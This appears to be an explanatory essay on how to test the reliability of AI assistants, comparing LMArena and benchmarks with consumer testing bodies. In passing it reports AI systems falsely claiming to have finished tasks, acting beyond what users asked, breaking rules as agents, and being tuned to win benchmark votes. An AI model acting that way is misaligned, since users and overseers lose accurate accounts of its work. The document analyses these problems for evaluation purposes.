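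Singh and colleagues found that training a small model on Arena data made it much better at Arena-style questions but no better at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They trained three copies of the model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. An AI judge compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts written by Arena users. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons, respectively, and scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU.

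The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. LMArena replied that a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge is not Arena, so the figure proves nothing about Arena scores. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the direction of the effect is harder to dismiss because visitors ask similar things from month to month. In January 2025, for example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

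The complaint about removed models also stands. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In its reply, Arena didn't contest the count and promised to mark retired models clearly. It now keeps a public list of them.

Removing a model can distort ratings because users' questions keep changing after its record is fixed. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was good at Russian but left the site early would have had little chance to benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on a gradually changing task and found that retiring one halfway through produced a different ranking. This matters less than the other problems for someone choosing among today's assistants, because current models face the same mix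 of questions.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the effect of style

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick went straight to second place on Arena. Users who tried it were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the public version.

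In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public inspection and added the public version of Maverick to the site. Under the current rules, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

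More votes wouldn't have exposed the problem, because new voters would still have been rating the customised version, and probably liking it. Anyone can check for this kind of mismatch by comparing the exact version name on the leaderboard with the one in the product.

Voters also tend to favor long answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when the content is no better. In 2024 Arena introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The calculation then estimates their effect across all the votes and separates it from the models' ratings.

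For example, suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of about 70 points. A's answers are longer, and the extra length alone would win 55% of votes between otherwise equal models, which is worth about 35 points. Subtracting this leaves a lead of about 35 points, so A would win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long.

The correction covers only what a computer can count. Flattery, jokes and a confident tone are harder to measure, so a chatty model can keep much of its advantage. The correction can also penalize long answers too heavily, since some are longer because they contain something useful that the others lack.

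### Preference and correctness

Voters choose the answer they prefer and may never find out whether it was true. To measure how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles for each of two pairs of models and had graduate students judge the answers again, without seeing the models' names, and check the facts with a search engine. Each battle took the students three to five minutes, longer than most visitors to a free website are likely to spend.

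The crowd agreed with the individual experts in 73% to 83% of battles. The experts agreed with each other in 79% of battles for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Most of the disagreement between experts came from prompts with no single right answer, but the researchers attributed the crowd's extra disagreement mainly to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. Expert checking also raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against Llama 2 13B, from 81% with the crowd to 89% and 87% with the two experts.

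Those models were far apart in quality, so the crowd still picked the right winner. Today's leading models are closer together, and small differences in style can outweigh large differences in accuracy. Suppose model A answers 20% of questions wrong and model B 10%, with independent errors, and voters notice a quarter of the errors. If they notice an error in only one answer, they vote for the other. Otherwise, they vote at random. B wins only about 51% of the votes, a lead of about 9 rating points, despite making half as many errors. A slightly more pleasant style that wins 53% of votes is worth about 20 points. If voters noticed every error, B would lead by about 35 points.

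Ratings are also purely relative. If both answers are wrong and the visitor clicks "both are bad", the vote can't lower both models' ratings, because the formula uses only the difference between those ratings. If every model on the site started making twice as many mistakes, the ratings might hardly move. A rating of 1,400 therefore doesn't measure how often a model is right.

Alongside its October 2026 funding, Arena launched an alignment ranking. According to IT之家, it covers whether models do things the user didn't ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the first version, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. This ranking comes much closer to measuring what people mean by unreliability than a general preference vote does.

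The votes are still good evidence of what a voter can judge by reading, such as whether an answer is clear, has the right tone, follows the instructions and addresses the question asked. Few other tests draw on so many real questions. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had voted, in more than 100 languages. But Chiang and colleagues warned that most voters were probably AI enthusiasts and researchers. According to Singh and colleagues, a sample of 33,000 Arena records contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

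Votes are most useful for finding large gaps between assistants and for comparing them on specific kinds of task. When Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Someone who wants help with code can learn more from a coding leaderboard than from the overall one, and can check some of the code by running it.

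## How independent consumer bodies compare products

Consumer organisations were comparing products long before AI assistants existed, and have had to solve many of the problems that informal rankings do not address. Three of the best known are Consumer Reports in the United States, started in 1936; Which? in Britain, started in 1957; and Stiftung Warentest, a foundation set up by the German parliament in 1964. Many such organisations run tests jointly through International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), a non-profit consortium owned by its more than 30 members.

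Their tests are expensive. Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* reports a yearly budget of more than $30 million for testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services, an average of roughly $3,000 each.

### The international guide

The two main international standards bodies have published general principles for this kind of work, ISO/IEC's *Comparative testing of consumer products and related services* (2017). ISO reviewed the guide in 2022 and left it unchanged. Its rules are recommendations, and they are short enough to list:

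- Testers should cover what is on the market, or explain why they left something out.
- They should test what ordinary customers get, pick samples at random and make sure that nobody slips in a special one. The product should still be on sale when the results appear.
- They should assess everything that matters to a user, or explain the limits.
- They should use published test methods where these exist, and validate any method of their own.
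- When they send a maker its results, they should include the list of characteristics and the methods. A maker that disagrees should promptly supply data. If a result looks exceptional, the testers should take further samples.
- The report should make clear when the testers acquired the samples and when they did the tests. They should correct major factual errors as early as possible.

Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was the kind of special sample the guide warns against. Under the same guide, Relum's choice of Botpress needed an explanation.

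According to an annex to the guide, comparative testers often examine only one sample of each product because they assume that every unit leaving the factory falls within the maker's own quality limits. They buy another only if they have reason to doubt the first.

They also normally send all the products to one laboratory. Official standards are designed to produce results that any accredited laboratory can reproduce, because a product has to pass or fail in the same way everywhere. A consumer test only has to be repeatable enough to rank the products consistently, so a second laboratory might get different figures. Similarly, two sound tests of AI assistants could give the same assistant 70% and 80%, so merging their scores into one table would be a mistake.

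### From plan to publication

Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), lists the steps of a product test in order. Staff collect suggestions from readers and colleagues, check what other testing organisations are doing and write a project description. They then survey the market, set the criteria for including a product, select the products and buy the samples in shops.

Consumer bodies cannot test every product, so their choice of products matters. According to *How we test*, Which? concentrates on top sellers and products with new features. Consumer Reports considers market demand and what its members care about.

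Buying products anonymously keeps makers from supplying unusually good units. Consumer Reports uses staff and "secret shoppers" who pay the full retail price, and it accepts no free samples for its ratings. It buys some products, such as house paint and food, in several parts of the country because they vary by region. AI assistants can vary similarly, as when British users got travel insurance advice that applied somewhere else.

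Stiftung Warentest next drafts the test programme, the document that sets out what the testers will measure and how. It discusses the draft with a panel of outside experts, including people from industry, then finalises it and sends it to the makers. *Wie berufene Industrieexperten zur Optimierung der Beratung in Fachbeiräten der Stiftung Warentest*, a leaflet from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), encourages industry members to submit new methods, data and even protests after the panel meeting too. They can mark data as confidential. The makers can influence the programme, but Stiftung Warentest decides what goes into it.

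An independent laboratory then runs the tests. Stiftung Warentest sends each maker the measurements of its own product before turning them into grades. This order is sensible because a maker can object that a measurement is wrong but has no grade yet to bargain over.

The staff grade and weight the results only after that. Someone else checks the finished article before publication, a step the foundation calls verification.

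#### Weights and caps

An overall score depends on how much each part counts. Suppose product A scores 80 for accuracy and 60 for clarity, and product B scores 70 and 80. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 74 to 73. If it counts for 60%, B wins by 74 to 72. A tester who picks the weights after seeing the results can decide which product wins, perhaps without meaning to. Stiftung Warentest prints the weights in its results tables, so readers can at least recalculate the total using their own weights.

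A weighted average alone can also hide a serious fault. German grades run from about 1 (very good) to 5 (unsatisfactory). If crash safety counted for 40% of the overall grade, a child seat that doesn't protect a child in a crash could get a 5.0 for safety and a 1.5 for everything else, and still be graded "satisfactory" (0.4 × 5.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.9).

If a vital part of a product fails, Stiftung Warentest caps the overall grade, however good the rest is. Consumer Reports takes points off instead. Its *Rating Methods* describes deductions for cars that get an inferior rating in a government or industry crash test, and for gear selectors that could let a parked car roll away.

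The same approach would suit AI assistants. If an assistant sometimes suggests a dangerous dose of a medicine, clear layout shouldn't make up for that in its rating, even if the assistant is pleasant and usually right.

### Who pays for the tests

None of the three organisations takes advertising. ICRT's *Application for membership of International Consumer Research & Testing* bars members from carrying paid advertisements in their publications and from letting any subsidy or sponsorship influence what they do or say. Applicants must submit two years of accounts and a breakdown of their income. Members must also try to stop others from reproducing their advice in a misleading way.

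Consumer Reports relies mostly on members and donors for funding, and Which? on subscriptions and "other commercial activities". Stiftung Warentest sells magazines, books and online access. It received its last federal grant in 2023, after building up enough capital to do without one. It also lists the use of its logo in advertising among the ways its results reach the public.

Consumer bodies get some of their income from the industries they test. Consumer Reports sells manufacturers subscriptions to its data and insights, through a programme meant to improve products before they reach the shops. The Australian consumer organisation CHOICE sells companies confidential testing in its own laboratories. This is a milder conflict of interest than taking advertisements, since a company can buy data about a bad rating but not a better rating. Readers should still want to know how large that income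 is.

Reader funding also restricts access to the results. ICRT doesn't allow its members to publish joint test results free of charge, so members have to put them behind a registration page or a paywall. The publicity studies described earlier are free to everyone, which helps explain why they spread more widely.

### Why reliability ratings come from owners

Consumer Reports bases its reliability scores for products such as cars and fridges on surveys of owners, not on laboratory tests. In a typical year it invites about 3 million members to answer its online product surveys, which cover up to 40 product categories. It asks how long they have had the product, how often they use it, whether it has broken or stopped working properly, and what went wrong. The ratings draw on the experiences of hundreds of thousands of people. Which? surveys thousands of owners for the same purpose.

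A laboratory that tests one unit can easily miss a fault that affects only some units. Suppose one in ten washing machines of a particular model breaks down within five years. A laboratory that buys a single machine has a 90% chance of getting one without the fault, and it can't wait five years to find out. Among 200 owners, about 20 would report a breakdown, give or take 4. That is accurate enough to distinguish this model from one with a 30% breakdown rate, but not from one with a 12% rate.

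Consumer Reports uses the history of a brand or model to estimate how a new one will hold up, and calls this estimate "predicted reliability." The estimate is one part of an overall score. For appliances and electronics, the other parts are laboratory tests, owner satisfaction, and data privacy and security.

Laboratories can speed up wear for some products. Stiftung Warentest runs beard trimmers through horsehair for the equivalent of seven years' use, then checks how well they still cut. This works because the engineers know roughly what wears a trimmer out.

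Owner surveys would be much less useful for AI assistants. Owners notice when a fridge stops cooling, but a user who gets a wrong answer about a tax deadline may find out months later or not at all, and a user who never finds out won't report the error. A survey could measure the faults that people do notice, such as outages, lost conversations and refusals to answer harmless questions, but someone has to check the answers to find out how often they are wrong.

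### When a careful test goes wrong

Good procedure doesn't prevent every failure. In 2023 a cordless lawnmower caught fire during a Stiftung Warentest endurance run that simulated ten years of use. The fire destroyed the test rig and several other mowers, and nobody could establish the cause. The foundation published the rest of the test on schedule and left out the endurance grades for every mower rather than estimate them.

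Errors that the testers don't notice are harder to deal with. In January 2007 Consumer Reports announced that only two of the twelve infant car seats it had crash-tested had done well. It believed it had simulated a side impact at 38 miles per hour, but the US road safety agency, NHTSA, looked at the data and concluded that the conditions matched a crash at more than 70. When the agency ran its own tests at close to the intended speed, the seats stayed in their bases. Consumer Reports withdrew the article two weeks after publishing it and asked outside experts to find out what had happened.

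The speed of a moving car is easy to confuse with the speed it gives to a car it hits. If a car hits a stationary car of the same weight and the two stick together, both move off at half the original speed. A test sled that suddenly moves a seat at 38 miles per hour therefore reproduces a hit from a car travelling at about 76. An outside laboratory had carried out the crash tests, but its independence did not protect against a mistake in the specification.

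#### The MacBook battery test

In December 2016 Consumer Reports declined to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro because its battery life varied widely between trials. One model lasted 16 hours in the first trial, 12.75 in the second and 3.75 in the third. The average was 10.8 hours, but the individual results differed from it by about 2 to 7 hours. Consumer Reports normally averages its trial results, but in this case it reported the lowest one.

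Apple traced the trouble to a setting that Consumer Reports uses in its battery test. The setting turns off the browser's cache, the store of pages already visited, so that the laptop has to load each page afresh. On the new MacBooks this triggered a bug in Apple's Safari browser. Apple fixed the bug, Consumer Reports repeated the test, and in January 2017 it recommended the laptops.

The test found a real bug, but it used a setting that few customers ever change, so the published figures were a poor guide to the battery life they would get. OpenAI made a similar objection, about web search, to the Which? money test. To judge such an objection, a tester needs to know which setting most users have, and can look into that before publication.

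#### Two German court cases

In late 2013 Stiftung Warentest rated Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate "unsatisfactory". The label promised natural flavouring, but the foundation said that one flavouring, piperonal, was made chemically. Ritter Sport denied this, citing an assurance from its supplier, and went to court. A Munich court banned the claim in January 2014, and a higher court upheld the ban that September. The foundation's article read as though it had proved how the piperonal was made, when it had only detected piperonal in the chocolate and inferred the production method.

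People who mark AI answers can easily make the same mistake. They can confirm that a court case an assistant cited doesn't exist, but if they write that the assistant "invented" it, they are guessing at the cause. The assistant may have copied the case from an inaccurate web page.

The more recent dispute concerns a smoke detector made by Pyrexx, which Stiftung Warentest rated "poor" in a 2020 test. Years later, the foundation withdrew the rating because unsuitable test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage, according to Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a commentary in the security trade press. By then Pyrexx had lost sales and customers' trust. In April 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held the foundation liable for the consequences of the faulty test, the newspaper taz reported.

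Since a 1975 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, German law has required a test to be neutral, competent and a genuine attempt to get things right, but has left testers free to choose among reasonable methods. MTR Legal's *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court* reports that court's view that freedom of opinion doesn't protect a grade if the procedure behind it had serious defects. The law firm's summary names no parties but seems to concern the Pyrexx case.

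Euro Security calls the ruling a turning point for product testing in Germany. The ruling may well make testers more careful, but it may also make them reluctant to publish a bad grade for a company that can afford a long lawsuit. Most of the companies behind the leading AI assistants can afford one.

The errors in the crash speed, the browser setting and the smoke detector test all arose in the test conditions, before anything was measured. Makers often know more than testers about how such conditions affect their products, which is a good reason to show them the programme and the data in advance. Doing so doesn't always prevent disputes, as Stiftung Warentest includes both steps in its procedure and still ended up in court with Ritter Sport and Pyrexx.

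### Applying the procedure to AI assistants

The best precedent for testing an AI assistant is probably the service test, rather than the kind of test used for washing machines. Stiftung Warentest sends trained people to use a service while posing as ordinary customers and to record what happens. In 2023 it took five typical vision problems to six chains of opticians. All six did only an adequate job of fitting the frames, and four did no better at centring the lenses. Higher prices did not guarantee better work. To test offices that help parents apply for child-raising benefit, it also asked them for help. A tester who puts everyday questions to ChatGPT from an ordinary account does much the same thing.

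Testers of AI assistants can easily be as independent and anonymous as consumer bodies are, and at lower cost than in a laboratory. They can pay for a normal subscription instead of accepting free credits or early access from a developer. Most of the budget would go to experts who mark the answers.

Like consumer bodies, a tester of AI assistants can fix the plan in advance. The tester can write down the products, settings, questions, marking rules and weights before seeing any answers, and deposit a dated copy with someone outside the project. If the results look odd, as they did with the MacBook, the tester can depart from the plan but has to say so.

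The right of reply is harder to apply to AI assistants. A testing body can safely show a washing machine maker the whole test programme, including the stains it uses. Consumer Reports notes that some companies build its everyday-use tests into their own quality checks. This is mostly good for customers, because a machine that removes those stains will remove similar ones at home. But an AI developer that sees the exact test questions can train its assistant to answer them, and this may not improve its answers to any others.

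A developer should see the method, the settings and the marking rules before the test, but not the questions. After the marking, it should see its own assistant's answers and marks, with enough time to object. The questions it sees then may be unusable in later tests, so the tester has to budget for writing new ones.

#### One sample is not enough

Some of the consumer bodies' habits would do harm if testers of AI assistants copied them. Testing a single dishwasher is reasonable because the factory makes thousands of near-identical ones, but a single answer from an assistant is more like one of the three MacBook trials. Testers of assistants should routinely take further samples, as the guide advises for exceptional results.

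The other difficulty is that a comparative test takes 9 to 18 months, according to *Consumerism and industrial products* (Corre, 2016). A dishwasher bought at the start will often still be on sale at the end. An assistant would have changed several times in that period without getting a new model number, so the test could not meet the guide's rule that the product should still be available.

Consumer bodies have already faced a milder form of this problem with electronics. Stiftung Warentest tests many multimedia products continuously and adds the results to an online database shortly after each test, without waiting for the magazine. In 2023 it shared tests of televisions, headphones, smartphones and antivirus software with its ICRT partners, which spread the cost and allowed them to cover nearly the whole market for many kinds of product. ICRT runs more than 60 large continuous tests this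 way. A similar test of assistants would use a smaller set of fresh questions every month or two and date every score. Sharing it across countries would be harder than sharing headphone tests, because the correct answers to questions about tax or tenancy differ by country.

### What consumer bodies have published on assistants

Which? has had experts score AI assistants, but most of what Consumer Reports has published about them is much less formal than its work on cars or fridges. In *Consumer Reports experts put AI chatbots to the test!*, Kraus describes a quiz in which Consumer Reports asked five chatbots about health and safety and compared the answers with its own experts' advice. Gemini was nearly right about carbon monoxide alarms but suggested putting one inside an attached garage, where the temperature can damage it. Copilot's advice on removing PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals,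 from tap water could lead someone to buy a filter that doesn't remove them. Meta AI barely mentioned the dangers of water beads, toys that can block a child's bowel or airway.

These are useful examples of what can go wrong. The report gives no scores, and three errors by three chatbots can't show which of the five is best.

For Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, the reporter Keith Barry asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most reliable three-row SUV. Their answers almost always included a very reliable Toyota and explained the choice well. They also recommended several cars with mediocre records, and ChatGPT suggested two that don't exist. Gemini gave the Lexus GX's Consumer Reports reliability score as 100 out of 100, when it was actually 46. Asking the assistants to rely only on primary sources improved the results.

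Barry also compared the answers with those from AskCR, Consumer Reports' own AI adviser, which complicates the organisation's position because it is judging other products against its own. AskCR launched in June 2024 and bases its answers on Consumer Reports' tests and articles. It left its trial phase after ten months and more than 200,000 users, according to Consumer Reports' *Making Conversation*. Consumer Reports' *Two Million Questions in AskCR* reports that the adviser took 16 months to reach its first million questions and 7 more to reach its second.

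Consumer Reports makes a fair argument for running AskCR, which is that AI isn't going away and an independent non-profit should show how to do it well, without advertising. But AskCR comes with a paid membership, and Consumer Reports promotes it as better than the commercial assistants. If Consumer Reports ever publishes a scored ranking of assistants, it will be judging its own competitors.

The design of the comparison in the car article also favoured AskCR. Barry judged reliability largely by Consumer Reports' ratings, which are AskCR's only source, so AskCR should do well. That is a good reason for a member to use it when buying a car, but it doesn't show how well it would handle a question on pensions. A fair ranking would have to leave AskCR out, or have an outside body choose the questions and mark the answers.

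The Swiss television programme Kassensturz commissioned a university, the FHNW, to run its test. The university gave ten chatbots 331 everyday, professional and creative tasks, far more than any of the reviewers' trials described earlier, and graded them on the Swiss school scale from 1 to 6. Microsoft announced the result under a headline about Copilot's overall rating of "Good", but a reader choosing between assistants would also need the other nine grades.

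## Deciding what reliability means

A tester must first define "reliable", because the word covers several properties that don't always go together. For example, an assistant that is usually right may answer the same question differently tomorrow, while one that knows less may acknowledge what it doesn't know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The survey's category of unreliability included false statements, inaccuracies and the work of checking answers.

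A definition for everyday assistants needs at least five parts:

- correctness: the share of answers that are right
- consistency: whether the assistant is equally right each time someone asks the same question
- robustness: whether it stays right when unimportant details change, such as the wording
- knowing its limits: whether it declines, or expresses doubt, when it would otherwise be wrong
- harm: how much damage the wrong answers do

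(Outages, which Relum mixed into its score, belong in a figure of their own.)

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds the software engineering principle that a reliability claim should specify the users and the conditions of use. Suppose one assistant gets 2% of general questions and 20% of tax questions wrong, while its rival gets 5% and 8% wrong. For someone who asks about tax one time in ten, the first assistant's error rate is 3.8% and the rival's is 5.3%. For a bookkeeper who asks about tax six times in ten, the rates are 12.8% and 6.8%. These two people should choose different assistants, so a single ranking would mislead one of them.

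### Measuring the parts separately

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, AI programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. They built the agents on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested them on 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that sometimes failed and with changed data formats.

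The researchers' measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on ability. An engineer can plan around a machine that always fails at the same job, but consistent failure is of little use to a member of the public who wants a right answer. A public ranking should therefore print this number only next to the share of correct answers.

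Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of releases, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, and hardly more reliable at all on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were merely reworded. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and tasks such as rebooking a flight are more complex than answering a question about pensions. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the most capable model is also the most reliable.

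### Scoring "I don't know"

Suppose two assistants each face 100 questions. Assistant A gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Assistant B gets 66 right and 4 wrong, and declines the other 30. A gives more correct answers, but B makes a fifth as many errors. To rank them, a tester has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

If a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points, then

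score = right answers − c × wrong answers

A scores 80 − 20c and B scores 66 − 4c. The two are equal when 14 = 16c, so c = 0.875.

| Cost of a wrong answer | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 64 |
| 0.875 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 62 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 |

A's results are what B would get if it guessed on the 30 questions it declined and got 14 of them right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with a chance p of being right gains p − (1 − p) × c points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). An assistant should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when a wrong answer loses one point, or more than 80% likely when it loses four. A test that counts only correct answers sets the penalty at zero, so even a wild guess can't lower the score. Developers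 who want to do well on such a test have a reason to build assistants that guess.

Declining also has a downside, since the user still has no answer. If each declined question loses a tenth of a point, B loses three points and overtakes A only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.06 points, instead of 0.875. An assistant that declined all 100 questions would make no errors but would be useless. If wrong answers lost four points each and declining lost none, it would tie with A. That may be a fair judgment of A for questions about medicine doses, but it would be absurd for questions about films.

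So the penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the kind of question, and the tester should fix it before seeing any answers, for the same reason as with weights. Publishing the three counts (right, wrong and declined) lets readers apply their own penalty. It also removes an ambiguity about error rates, because B was wrong on 4% of the questions asked but 5.7% of those it answered.

An assistant can also answer and say how sure it is. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right. Scale AI stresses the importance of calibration and reports it on its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, but ranks the models by accuracy. A model could therefore come first while being badly overconfident.

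A well-calibrated assistant can still fail to show users which answers to check. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and says "80% sure" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures, using the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA the ability to distinguish successes from failures had not, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

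### Questions about government services

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, has tested abstention on questions where a wrong answer can be expensive. Its benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, contains more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs, generated from the government website gov.uk, on matters such as benefits, taxes, immigration and employment. The researchers measured the factual accuracy of 11 models, how often they abstained and how long their answers were.

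Models of all sizes were competitive, including those that anyone can download, but ODI found that high variance and "long tails" undermined trust in them. A long tail here means that a few answers are far worse than the rest, which an average can hide. Suppose two assistants both average 90 out of 100. One scores 90 every time because it always leaves out some small detail. The other scores 100 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time, when it wrongly tells a carer that they can't claim a benefit. A tester can expose the difference by reporting the share of answers that score below, say, 50 alongside the average.

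The models also tended to answer even when they lacked the information. ODI argues that giving no advice on these questions is better than giving bad advice, which amounts to penalizing wrong answers heavily. That seems right for benefits and immigration, where the user can usually ask the responsible office instead.

The models tended to give long answers, but when the researchers made them say less, they sometimes made more errors and used material from elsewhere on the web instead of official guidance. A tester who imposes a word limit to make marking easier may therefore also change the error rate.

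### Right once and right every time

Repeated attempts can make the same assistant look almost perfect or rather unreliable, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose it has a chance p of answering a question correctly on each try, and it gets k independent tries. Then

chance of being right at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of being right every time = p^k

With p = 0.97 and k = 4, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.03⁴, or about 99.9999%, while the chance of all four answers being right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

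The at-least-once figure is useful when a right answer is easy to recognise. A programmer can run four versions of some code and keep the one that works, but someone asking about a tax deadline can't pick the right answer out of four without already knowing the deadline. The every-time figure also matters for long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, a task with 23 steps is more likely to fail than to succeed.

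Both formulas assume that every question is equally difficult for the assistant, but in practice errors cluster on certain questions. Suppose an assistant is always right on 94 questions out of 100 and has an even chance on the other six. Its single-try average is 97%. It will be right four times out of four on 94.4% of the questions (94 + 6 × 0.5⁴), rather than the 89% the formula gives, and right at least once on 99.6%. For the same single-try average, clustering always raises the every-time score and lowers the at-least-once score. A tester therefore can't work out either score from the single-try average and has to ask each question several times.

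### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), applies the every-time rule to a question and its close variants together. The researchers started with elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, and added other simple questions. They used these to draw up a list of 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, and then wrote new questions that each tested one skill.

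They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a failure by a leading model had to look absurd. One published example shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

This process produced 321 questions. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that three variations in each family change the wording, objects or layout of an original question but keep its logic. At least three out of four human raters answered each original question correctly. On average the raters got 90.8% right on a single attempt, so the questions are easy but not trivial.

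#### How the score works

A model passes a family if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 right answers in total. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass⁴, and they sampled each prompt six times. A common way to get a four-attempt score from six samples is to average over all 15 ways of picking four of them. If one of the six answers is wrong, 5 of the 15 selections exclude it, so the prompt scores one third. The published scores fit this kind of averaging, since the top score of 92.4% would be 125.7 of the 136 families, which is not a whole number.

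The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on the every-time measure. GPT-6.2 Sol came second to Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third. Google's flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Astra's results show how much errors cluster. It was right on 97.8% of single tries and got 16 out of 16 right 92.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be only about 70% (0.978¹⁶).

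The every-time score is also easy to misread. In a December article, Rojas writes that about one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model. That figure is the share of families in which at least one of the 16 answers was wrong. Only about one in 45 of Astra's individual answers was wrong.

To calculate 95% confidence intervals, the researchers had a computer draw 136 families at random from the exam, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of those scores forms the interval. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the draws used whole families, which makes sense because the four prompts in a family are so alike. With 136 families, Astra's score has a standard error of at most 2.3 percentage points, so its interval should run from roughly 88% to 97%. A lead of two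 or three points over the next model could easily be luck. Astra's 12-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is about three times the standard error of that gap, so it is unlikely to be luck.

#### What the exam leaves open

Errors in interpreting images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). More than half of the exam's prompts (316 of 544) include images. More reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. A separate score for the 57 text-only families would be more useful to someone who only types questions about consumer rights.

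How Google chose the questions also limits what the scores mean. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability, which needs questions that represent the intended use. Humanity's First Exam began as a search for faults, since every original question was one that some model had already got wrong. Astra's score of 92.4% therefore doesn't mean that it fails on 7.6% of everyday topics. Its actual failure rate could well be lower on easy questions, and the exam doesn't cover hard ones. Google also ran the models without web search, code tools or standing instructions, so the results may not apply to the assistants people use.

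Google competes with the other companies in the ranking, and it keeps 432 of the prompts private. This stops other developers from training on them, but outsiders can check only the 112 public ones. Two models from a rival came first, which is reassuring. The choice of questions may even have put Google at a disadvantage, though not necessarily on purpose. Of the five models used to pick them, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's. If new models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than for GPT. An independent tester could avoid this problem by using the same number of models from each company to pick questions, or by choosing questions without looking at any model's failures.

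### How much harm an error does

An assistant that often names the wrong film director is unreliable but not dangerous. Zhao points out that, in general, frequent harmless errors can lower reliability without creating a safety hazard. Conversely, an assistant with a very low error rate can still be dangerous if it occasionally tells someone to take two medicines that are unsafe together.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which it broke a rule by the average severity of those cases, and subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that does something seriously harmful in 1% of tasks. Most people would much prefer the agent with the minor violations.

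Averaging safety with the other parts would hide the danger even more, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a limit that an agent has to meet, much like Stiftung Warentest's caps. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a customer might at least notice.

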